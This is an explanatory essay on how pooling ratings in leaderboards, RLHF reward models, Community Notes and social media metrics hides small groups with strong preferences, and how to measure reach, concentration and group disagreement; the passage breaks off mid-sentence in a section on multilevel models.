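# How pooled ratings misrepresent small groups with strong preferences

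## What pooling ratings means and what it discards

A pooled rating is a single number or model that represents the judgements of many people, such as the familiar star average under a product. Social networks, public rankings of AI systems and companies that train chatbots also pool ratings, though less visibly. In all these cases, the strong preferences of a few people can disappear from the result or dominate it, depending on how the ratings are pooled.

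A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer or a user who clicks. A rating scores one item by itself, while a preference comparison records which of two responses a rater chose. Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, illustrates the difference with an annotator who gives a sentence about Paris 4 out of 5 and, in a separate task, prefers a longer answer about the city to the single word "Paris". Comparisons suit questions that have no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. They are also easier than writing answers, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. Clicks, likes and shares are ratings in a looser sense, because the company running the platform takes them as signs of interest.

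Pooling means combining such judgements into one number or one model without keeping track of who gave which.

### Where pooled figures turn up

Most people probably encounter pooled ratings in social network feeds. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release and found that a model predicts the probability of each of 15 ways the viewer might react to a candidate post. The post's base score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. That release left out the weights in use, but *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives some from the 2023 system: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, a 10% chance that the viewer would like a post added 0.05 to its score, while a 1% chance of a reply added 0.135. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August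 2026. Each score is for one viewer, but the model learned to make its predictions from the behaviour of many users.

Fact-check notes are selected differently. On X, volunteers write short Community Notes to add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. Meta runs a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page says that contributors who have usually disagreed in their past ratings must agree that a note helps, so majority rule does not decide what is published. This type of scoring rule, called a bridging rule, keeps some of the information about who rated that a plain average discards.

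Leaderboards for AI models also pool ratings. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare chatbots. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie or neither. The site then names the models. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model uses the votes to give each chatbot a single quality score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one chatbot beats the other. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The French government backs a similar site, Compar:IA, which has about 137,000 decisive French-language votes across 116 models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out that rankings from such sites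 measure what people prefer and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

Developers also use comparisons to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons from raters over a wide range of prompts and fit a reward model to them. This second model gives any response a single score, which is higher if raters would be more likely to choose that response. The chatbot then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human raters never see most of these responses, so the reward model's score replaces their judgement. RLHF is now only one part of the training that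 follows a model's initial training on text, alongside practice on problems with checkable answers, but it still shapes much of a chatbot's tone and style.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this training as an implicit vote. It turns conflicting judgements into one scoring rule. The fitting method in effect combines the judgements by a Borda count, which scores an option by its average rate of winning against the others. This happens whether or not the developers meant to choose a voting rule.

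### Four kinds of lost information

Pooling can discard who rated, how often each person rated, how strongly they cared, and in what situation they judged.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that produce the same leaderboard, though it suits one much better than the other. Both populations rate six chatbots, *a* to *f*. In the divided population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed population, ten equal groups hold ten different rankings, chosen so that every head-to-head contest still comes out 60 to 40 with the same winner. Arena's method works from the head-to-head results, so it gives both populations the same leaderboard, with *a* at the top and *f* at the bottom. This is a good result for the mixed population, since everyone's favourite is among the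 top three. In the divided population, the top three are the chatbots that 40% of users like least, and those users' favourite is last.

Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help an analyst tell the two populations apart, because that requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Real users do not split so neatly, but in simulations that drew on Arena data, Haghtalab and colleagues found that the standard method could still fail their test of fair representation. A method fails if too large a group prefers some chatbot outside the top places to every chatbot in them.

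When pooled judgements train a chatbot, users in the minority get a product that suits them badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so training on the average pushes the model towards directness. A user in the minority on formality, level of detail and style is poorly served on all three at once. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting among annotators can under-represent whole demographic groups. Minority preferences can also be lost before any pooling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, acknowledges that its annotators followed fixed guidelines instead of their own tastes, and that this may not fully capture minority preferences.

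Pooling often discards the number of judgements each person made, too. Arena, in its *FAQ*, invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like. Paid annotation can be just as uneven. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, gathered comparisons for an early assistant. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. The team vetted these workers by the quality of their dialogues and did not check whether their choices matched anyone else's. A later check found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The pool of workers changed as the project went on, but the total number of comparisons in such a dataset does not show how few people supplied most of them.

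Reporting the number of people alongside the number of votes is easy. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site that ranks AI generators of three-dimensional objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority of users vote far more than the rest. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a steep imbalance on X's Community Notes, where the most active 10% of raters gave 61.5% of all ratings.

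Preference datasets tend to lose the strength of raters' preferences even when it was recorded. Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers indicate how strong their preferences were. Bai and colleagues used this information to exclude the weakest preferences, then treated every remaining comparison as a binary choice of equal weight. Lambert reports that almost everyone does something similar, reducing graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. If one rater finds the rejected response rather clumsy and another finds it insulting, both judgments are recorded identically.

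Some evidence suggests that the grades carry information worth keeping. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. With ten people and 75 repeated comparisons, the size of that gap is very uncertain, though its direction is as expected.

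People often work out a preference on the spot, and the result depends on the wording of the question, the order of the options and whatever is on their mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that this affects much of the data behind chatbots. One annotator may also take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. That shift is probably not all noise, because the removed annotators may also have held different views from those who remained.

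Timing also matters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that after a note is displayed, raters whose outlook resembles its author's become more favourable to it, while raters with a dissimilar outlook become less favourable. The note itself doesn't change, but different people may be rating it, or the same sort of people may be judging it in a more heated setting. A running total of "helpful" ratings doesn't separate these two effects.

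### One hundred people, two options

The way preferences are counted can change which option wins. Suppose one hundred people have to choose between options A and B. Ten of them value A at 10 and B at 0. The other ninety value A at 4 and B at 5, so they slightly prefer B but would hardly mind getting A.

| What gets counted | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one vote each | 10 | 90 | B |
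| Average value per person | 4.6 | 4.5 | A |
| Votes, if each of the ten votes 30 times and the rest vote once | 300 | 90 | A |

B wins 90 to 10 by headcount, which looks nearly unanimous, but A narrowly wins on average rating. A gets 100 points from the ten and 360 from the ninety, so its average across all 100 people is 4.6. B gets nothing from the ten and 450 from the ninety, for an average of 4.5. If the ten had rated A at 8 instead of 10, A's average would have been 4.4 and B would have won.

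A gets 300 of the 390 votes, or 77%, though nobody has changed their mind. The ten cast thirty votes each, far more than they need, since they would tie with nine each and win with ten. The 77% doesn't measure how much the ten care, because they would cast the same 300 votes if they only slightly preferred A and had a lot of free time. If a site averaged the values over votes instead of people, the two effects would compound, giving A about 8.6 and B about 1.2.

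A reward model fitted to these votes would learn that raters choose A 10% of the time if the developers used one comparison per person, but 77% of the time if they used all 390. If the data didn't record who cast each vote, the developers couldn't tell whether the 300 votes for A came from ten people voting thirty times each or three hundred people voting once.

One way of counting gives a group almost no weight while another gives the same group too much, so the first question to ask about any pooled figure is whether it counts people, amounts of value, or acts.

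The arithmetic is the same whoever the ten are. They might be blind users for whom A is the only layout that works with a screen reader, devoted fans of a singer, or committed partisans. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes users on the messaging app Telegram who tried to push fact-checks already rated "Helpful" back to "Needs More Ratings", where the public would not see them. A group's intensity is how much its members care or how much they do. It is not evidence that they are right, and whether strong preferences deserve more weight is a separate question.

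## Reach and volume: counting people and counting acts

In the example of the hundred people, 100 voters cast 390 votes. The 390 is the volume, which means the number of acts (views, likes, shares or ratings), however few people performed them. The 100 is the reach, the number of distinct people who saw or did something. Frequency is how many times each person acted. The three always satisfy

volume = reach × average frequency

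so here 390 = 100 × 3.9. A video with a million views may have had a million viewers who watched it once, or 50,000 who watched it 20 times each. A website needs only a counter to measure volume, but to measure reach it has to recognise people when they come back.

### Why totals do not add up across items

Suppose a campaign publishes 50 posts and each has 10,000 viewers. The volume is 500,000 views, but the reach could be anywhere from 10,000 to 500,000 people.

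| Who saw the posts | Reach | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10,000 people saw every post | 10,000 | 50 |
| 5,000 regulars saw every post, and each post had 5,000 other viewers who saw no other post | 255,000 | about 2 |
| Nobody saw more than one post | 500,000 | 1 |

The combined reach is at least the reach of the most-viewed post and at most the sum of the reaches of all the posts. The separate figures for each post can't narrow that range, so an analyst needs data showing which posts each person saw. In the middle case, even the average of about two posts per person is misleading, because the regulars saw 50 and everyone else saw one.

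Published totals often count acts rather than people. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the 20 most widely viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had a total of 776.3 million views. That is more than twice the country's population, so the total must count many people more than once. We can't tell from it how many people saw at least one of the posts.

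Similar confusion surrounded the posts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, spread around the 2016 US election. Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen such content over two years. Twitter said that users had viewed it 288 million times in two and a half months. Facebook's number is a reach and Twitter's is a volume, so the larger number doesn't mean that more people saw the posts on Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, treat the 288 million views as an extreme upper bound on the number of people who saw the posts. They use Twitter's count of 1.4 million likes, retweets and other interactions as an extreme lower bound, since most viewers never interact. Interactions are also acts, however, so fewer than 1.4 million people may have made them. The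 upper bound didn't narrow the estimate, because it far exceeded the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter.

Eady and colleagues got a usable estimate of reach by counting people. They searched the Twitter timelines of 1,496 survey respondents for the Russian posts, and about 63% of the timelines contained at least one. That suggests a reach of roughly 32 million Americans over eight months. This is potential exposure, because people don't read everything in their timelines.

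The individual data also showed how uneven the exposure was. By the study's figures, respondents had roughly 680,000 Russian posts in their timelines, an average of about 450 each. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the total, or more than 30,000 posts each. The least exposed 90% accounted for only 2%, or about ten posts each in eight months. A reach of 32 million and an average of 450 are both fair summaries of the same data, but neither describes a typical user's exposure.

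### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of people accounts for a large share of the volume. The fullest way to show it is a Lorenz curve. An analyst orders people from least to most active and plots, for each share of people *p*, the share of the volume *L*(*p*) that the least active *p* produced. If everyone is equally active, the curve is a straight diagonal. The larger the share of the volume that comes from a few people, the further the curve falls below the diagonal before rising steeply at the end.

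Two figures summarize the curve. A top share is the fraction of the volume that the most active people produced, so the share of the top 10% is 1 − *L*(0.9). The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, which equals 1 minus twice the area under the curve. It is 0 when everyone is equally active and approaches 1 when one person in a large population does everything.

In the 100-person example, the ninety people who voted once cast 90 of the 390 votes, so *L*(0.9) is 0.23 and the top 10% cast 77%. The curve consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.23) and one from there to (1, 1). The area under them is 0.104 + 0.062, or about 0.165, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.165, or about 0.67. When there are two groups and everyone within each group is equally active, the Gini coefficient equals the more active group's share of the volume minus its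 share of the people, which here is 0.77 − 0.10 = 0.67.

A Gini coefficient is easy to misread by itself. It would also be 0.67 if 67 of the hundred people never voted and the other 33 voted equally often, though no small group would dominate the voting. The top share distinguishes the two cases, since the top 10% would cast about 30% of the votes in this case instead of 77%.

The coefficient also depends on whether silent people count. If another 900 people had visited the site without voting, including them would raise it from 0.67 to 0.97. Real groups contain many such people. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) reports on 520 people admitted to private political discussion groups on Reddit. Over four weeks, 331 of them wrote 5,819 comments and the other 189 wrote none. That is an average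 of about 11 comments per member, or nearly 18 per commenter.

Small totals can also make light activity look like extreme concentration. If 1,000 people cast only 100 votes between them, at least 900 cast none, so the coefficient is at least 0.9 even if nobody votes twice. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) measures how individual users spread their comments over the communities of two discussion sites, and corrects for this effect by working out the lowest value possible for each user's number of comments.

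### How concentrated activity is in practice

*Friends as Sensors* (2026) gives some of the most recent figures for X. In its random sample of 9,741 authors, the mean number of messages per author was 2,812 and the median was 716, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Impressions, which count how often posts appeared to other users, were more unequal, with a mean of 325,000 per author, a median of 20,000 and a coefficient of 0.91. In a second sample, of better-connected accounts, mean impressions were about 175 times higher but both coefficients were almost the same, which is possible because the Gini coefficient measures how a total is divided among people, not how large it is.

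Concentration differs more between platforms than between topics. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) compared several social networks and found that datasets from the same platform had similar concentration even when they covered different subjects. It argues that recommendation systems and other design choices probably matter, along with users' habits. Its Gini coefficients were computed after taking logarithms to reduce the effect of extreme values, so they are not comparable to the ordinary Gini coefficients above.

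*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports far steeper concentration in the sharing of false news. The researchers matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records so that they could study real voters. They counted a link as fake news if its publisher looked like a news outlet but lacked a newsroom's checks on accuracy, and did not classify individual stories. Between August and early December 2016, 0.1% of this panel made 79.8% of the shares of such links. The median member of that 0.1% tweeted 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted about once in ten days.

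Since 0.1% of that panel is only about 16 people, the exact figure is not very reliable, but a much larger study supports the general pattern. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered voters who were active on Twitter during the 2020 election. The top 2,107 sharers of fake news, or 0.3% of the panel, accounted for 80% of the fake news shared. For other political news, it took the top 11,199 people, or 1.7%, to reach 80%, so fake news sharing was several times more concentrated. Most of the supersharers seem to have shared fake news by hand. At most about 7% were bots, and three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets.

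Concentration figures can differ because researchers rank people differently. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) studied conspiracy theories on X and found that seven accounts, 0.1% of users, accounted for 12.35% of the conspiracy-related tweets in its data. That share is much lower than Grinberg and colleagues' 79.8%, but the study ranked accounts by influence, using retweets, rather than by number of posts, which by definition gives the largest possible top share.

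Labels can also mislead. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) reports that 8% of users in its main network were creators of fake news and 92% were consumers. Under the definition used, which comes from earlier work, an account is a creator if at least 20% of its tweets are fake news and a consumer otherwise. The 92% figure is therefore based on what people posted, although the word "consumer" suggests it is based on what they read.

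### Mistaking high volume for wide support

Someone who sees the same opinion in hundreds of posts may conclude that a large part of the public holds it. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* by asking participants to guess the results of an earlier study of Reddit. In that study, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months, and these accounts had written 33% of all content on the site, toxic or not. Participants guessed, on average, that about 38% of accounts had posted something toxic and that those accounts had produced about 38% of the content. Their estimate of the share of accounts was more than ten times too high, although their estimate of the share of content was close.

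Participants seem to have understood what counted as toxic. In a second study, they could usually tell which sample comments the software had classified as toxic, yet all but 8 of 185 still overestimated the number of accounts posting such comments. The size of the error depends on the definition, however. The 3.1% figure applies when a comment counts only if the software predicts that 90% of readers would find it severely toxic. If 50% of readers is enough, 33.1% of accounts qualify, and participants' average guess across all three studies, 41%, is only about 8 points too high. People also tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, so social media may be only part of the cause. This tendency to guess towards the middle could also explain why participants estimated volume so accurately.

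Still, in a third study, participants who learned the true figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country than participants who read about Reddit's history. Their general trust in other people did not change measurably.

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, quoted in Lloyd's *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), compares social media to a funhouse mirror that distorts society's reflection. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Oswald and four co-authors, argues that this distortion misleads researchers as well as ordinary users, because a small, very active minority writes most online political content. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a further step in the argument, which is that researchers' findings reach legislators and people who don't use social media. The preprint suggests showing users how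 many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, which would help them see how many readers stay silent. However, a view count is also a measure of volume, since it can include the same reader many times.

A minority that posts often can seem angrier than it is, as well as larger, because readers can misjudge how strongly posters feel. In a field survey on Twitter, the psychologist William Brady asked people how outraged they were when they wrote a post, then asked others to judge the writers' outrage from the post. The observers tended to infer more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, such misjudgments led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups.

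A high volume of comments is weak evidence of strong feelings, even among the people who wrote them. In the Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues offered members of some groups $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment. The payment made participation more equal but had no detectable effect on the political attitudes they measured. People will evidently write more for reasons other than caring more. Tolerance for unpleasantness also matters. Members who found the discussions toxic were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, those who saw more toxicity wrote more. A count of comments therefore mixes interest in the subject with tolerance for unpleasantness, free time and whatever the site rewards.

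The result also depends on which kind of act is counted. Budak and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. The publicly shared links made fake news look like a larger part of people's reading than it was.

A small group's output can still be important. The supersharers produced most of the volume, and a much larger number of people were in a position to see it. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2% of the voters for whom they had full network data, about 33,000 people, followed at least one supersharer. That is roughly 16 people for every supersharer. Following is only a rough measure of exposure, since followers miss many posts and other people see the same posts through retweets. But about a quarter of the fake news that an average follower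 could see came from supersharers, and 11.3% of followers had no other source of it.

A small number of active people also doesn't mean that support is small. People who never post may agree with those who do, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

### Mistaking a low average for no harm

Conversely, a low average does not show that nobody has a problem. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* analysed about 8.2 million tweets with links, posted by one group of Twitter users, and found that about 0.47% linked to unreliable websites. If everyone posted the same number of links, that average could arise because every user linked to such a site about once in 200 links, or because about one user in 200 linked to nothing else and the others never did.

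Actual exposure is much closer to the lopsided case. Grinberg and colleagues estimated that 1% of their panel received 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. Budak and colleagues review research which found that 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. A platform that reported only average exposure would almost completely hide these people.

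Budak and colleagues nonetheless use low averages to criticise much of the public alarm about misinformation. The Russian posts that reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. The percentage is more relevant to a claim about mass persuasion, because it shows how little of a typical person's reading the posts supplied. In the same review, they recommend that platforms and researchers measure exposure among the heaviest users, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. This is compatible with their criticism, which concerns the typical user.

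It is harder to establish whether heavy exposure causes harm, because the people who see the most may have gone looking for it and may already believe it. In Eady and colleagues' study, strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, and the Russian campaign favoured the Republican candidate, Donald Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the posts had no effect. But its estimates rest mainly on the heavily exposed respondents, so they count against the assumption that the heaviest users must have been the most changed.

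A newer study, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026), found a similar result for users in general. It combined two large surveys with records of people's online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This result also describes a broad population, so a small group could become much worse at telling true claims from false ones without changing the overall estimate much. Some harms, such as violence, need only a few people. Budak and colleagues cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. Their co-author David Rothschild accepts in the University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* that misinformation can have a large impact even if it is rare.

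Most of the low averages also come from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms make less effort to remove it there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, and only 13% of that time went to content from outside the United States.

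## Average, majority and consensus

Counting people instead of ratings shows how many people contributed to a pooled figure, but not how much they agree. An average, or mean, is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. A majority exists when more than half of the raters make the same choice. Consensus is agreement within each relevant group, not only among all raters combined.

Many researchers use "consensus" more loosely. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread through populations, explains that studies of yes-or-no questions typically measure consensus by the size of the majority. By that measure, 90% agreement is close to full consensus, whoever the other 10% are. The group-based definition is harder to apply because an analyst has to know or work out who belongs to which group.

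### Two hard cases

Suppose 100 people rate a film from 1 to 5 and the mean is 3. Everyone may have given it a 3, or 50 people may have given it a 1 and the other 50 a 5. In the divided audience, the mean describes a lukewarm opinion that nobody holds. The median, or middle rating, is also 3 for both audiences. If one person in the divided audience switched from 5 to 1, the median would drop to 1, while the mean would fall only to 2.96.

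The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean, differs between the two audiences. It is 0 when everyone gives a 3. When the audience splits evenly between 1 and 5, it is 2, the highest value possible on this scale. A bar chart of the ratings would also show the split.

A chart of the pooled ratings cannot show whether the people who reject a plan all belong to the same community. Suppose a town has ten communities of ten people, and 90 of the 100 residents approve of a plan. The ten who reject it could be spread evenly, with one in each community, or they could make up one entire community. The mean, the majority and the standard deviation are the same in both cases. However, the lowest approval rate in any community is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second, and only the first case has a consensus.

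The total hides the tenth community because overall approval is a weighted average of the groups' approval rates:

overall approval = (share of group 1 × its approval) + (share of group 2 × its approval) + …

A group that makes up 10% of raters can lower the overall approval rate by at most 10 percentage points, and a group of 2% by at most 2 points, however strongly its members object. If most people in every group approve, then most people overall approve, but most people overall can also approve when most members of one group do not.

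Deciding which groups are relevant takes judgement. If an analyst divides the town finely enough, each of the ten objectors becomes a group of one, and a single objection rules out consensus. If the analyst doesn't divide it at all, consensus only means a majority. A claim of consensus is hard to assess unless the analyst names the groups.

### What a single label leaves out

Datasets used to train AI models often keep one label per item, usually the one most raters chose. *Hidden Consensus* tested what this discards. Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three responses per prompt. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and they could accept all of a prompt's responses or none. The study uses the date of Malaysia's independence to show why several answers might be acceptable. Malaya became independent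 in 1957, but the federation of Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses had majority support, meaning the support of at least two of the three raters. Picking a single winner for each prompt discarded the others and made response A look much more popular than B or C. A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73.

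These figures are weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than they seem. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. A's lead doesn't mean much either, because a tie-breaking rule chose the winner for 44 prompts. With random acceptance, and with ties going to A before B and to B before C, A would win about 56 prompts on average, B about 31 and C about 19.

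The participants gave a written reason for each judgement, so they were not choosing at random. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, all three raters accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted a response that explained the link between language and national identity. The study's firmest lesson is that making raters choose one response will always produce a winner, even when they would have been content with several.

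Choosing a single label can also settle a disagreement about where to draw the line between two categories. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each of which three crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the crowdworkers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the part of the dataset reserved for testing, they disagreed on 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

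Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the majority label. It was right on about 80% of the posts that raters had agreed on and 58% of the posts they had disputed. Some drop in accuracy on disputed posts is unavoidable, because the test treated the majority label as correct even where a third of the raters had rejected it. When the classifier was wrong about a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Training on the proportions of labels, such as two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive, made no significant difference to accuracy.

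Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that led to their decision. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half. These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but used different thresholds when labeling the post.

Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post are too few to tell a real difference of judgement from a misreading. Suppose everyone agrees about a post, but each rater picks the wrong one of two labels by mistake 10% of the time. The three labels will then fail to match 27% of the time. If opinion is instead divided 80 to 20, three random raters will give identical labels 52% of the time. If a community makes up 10% of the pool, 73% of such trios will include none of its members, and where a trio includes only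 one, the other two raters can outvote that person. Asking the same raters again would help to tell mistakes from lasting disagreement, but most datasets record each judgement only once.

### Comparing groups when membership is known

Researchers can look for divided communities directly if they have more raters per item and some information about who the raters are. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection built for this purpose. It includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 American raters judged every conversation and reported their gender, age group, and race or ethnicity. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 104. They counted a rater as finding a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar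 problems.

A safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the raters' majority label 34% of the time. In most of these cases, the expert thought the conversation unsafe and the majority thought it safe. Many raters can object to a conversation even when the majority labels it "safe", so the simplest improvement is to report each group's results next to the total.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 (59%) called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. Lynching was mainly a form of violence against Black Americans, so a real difference is plausible. But with groups this small, a handful of the 350 conversations would show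 a gap this large by chance even if Black and White raters held the same views. The example is therefore a reason to look further but does not prove a general difference between the groups.

#### How small groups limit precision

Small groups are hard to study even in large pools. If a pool of 1,000 raters reflects the population, a community that makes up 2% of the population will supply only 20 of them. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* approve, the 95% margin of error is about

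1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This margin is widest when *p* is one half. For 20 people, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or about 22 percentage points, so an observed approval rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from 28% to 72%.

| Group's share of 1,000 raters | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 50% | 500 | ±4 points |
| 10% | 100 | ±10 points |
| 2% | 20 | ±22 points |
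| 1% | 10 | ±31 points |

To estimate the approval rate in the 2% group to within 5 points, a researcher would need about 384 of its members, which means recruiting more than 19,000 people at random. Asking the same 20 people to rate more items would give a clearer picture of those 20, but they might still be unusual members of their community. Researchers can instead recruit extra members of small groups, as Aroyo and colleagues did when they aimed for equal numbers across combinations of age and ethnicity. Researchers who also want a figure for the whole population then have to weight each group by its share of that population.

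#### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups can have the same average and still judge individual items differently. An analyst can check for this by asking whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn the comparison into a ratio:

group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

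Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within a group. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A similar measure compares raters across groups. If the ratio of within-group to cross-group agreement is well above 1, the group probably has a shared outlook that others lack.

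In the DICES data, White men agreed with each other more (0.218) than with everyone else (0.173), a ratio of 1.26, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed with each other less (0.073) than with other raters (0.134), a ratio of 0.54, so an average of their ratings would not represent a common view. Gender alone and age alone had no significant effect, so an analyst who compared only men with women would have missed both results.

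Ordinary significance tests assume that ratings are independent, but each rater in these data supplied hundreds of them, so Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the demographic details among the raters, left every rater's judgements in place, and recalculated the ratio, repeating this many times. If shuffled groups rarely produced a ratio as extreme as the real one, chance was an unlikely explanation.

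Testing many groups makes false positives likely. If a researcher tests 20 groups that don't really differ, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and compares the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It aims to keep false positives to no more than 5% of the reported differences, on average. Five combinations of race and gender had ratios significantly different from 1 before this correction, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after it, and only nine of the 104 raters were White men.

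The results that failed the correction may still be true. A small group needs a very large difference to pass a strict test, so a correction that reduces false positives also makes real differences in small groups harder to detect. Larger samples help. In a second dataset, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged offensive posts, and several regional groups passed the same correction, including raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

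#### Models for thin groups

When a group has only a few members, one unusually strict person can make the whole group look strict. Multilevel models reduce this risk by estimating several influences at once. Homan and colleagues' simplest model treats a rater's tendency to call a conversation unsafe as the sum of an overall level, an adjustment for that rater and an adjustment for that conversation. Their next model adds effects for race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The adjustment for each rater stops the model from treating hundreds of judgements by one person as the views of hundreds of people.

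Multilevel models can also pull the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. A simple version of the calculation is

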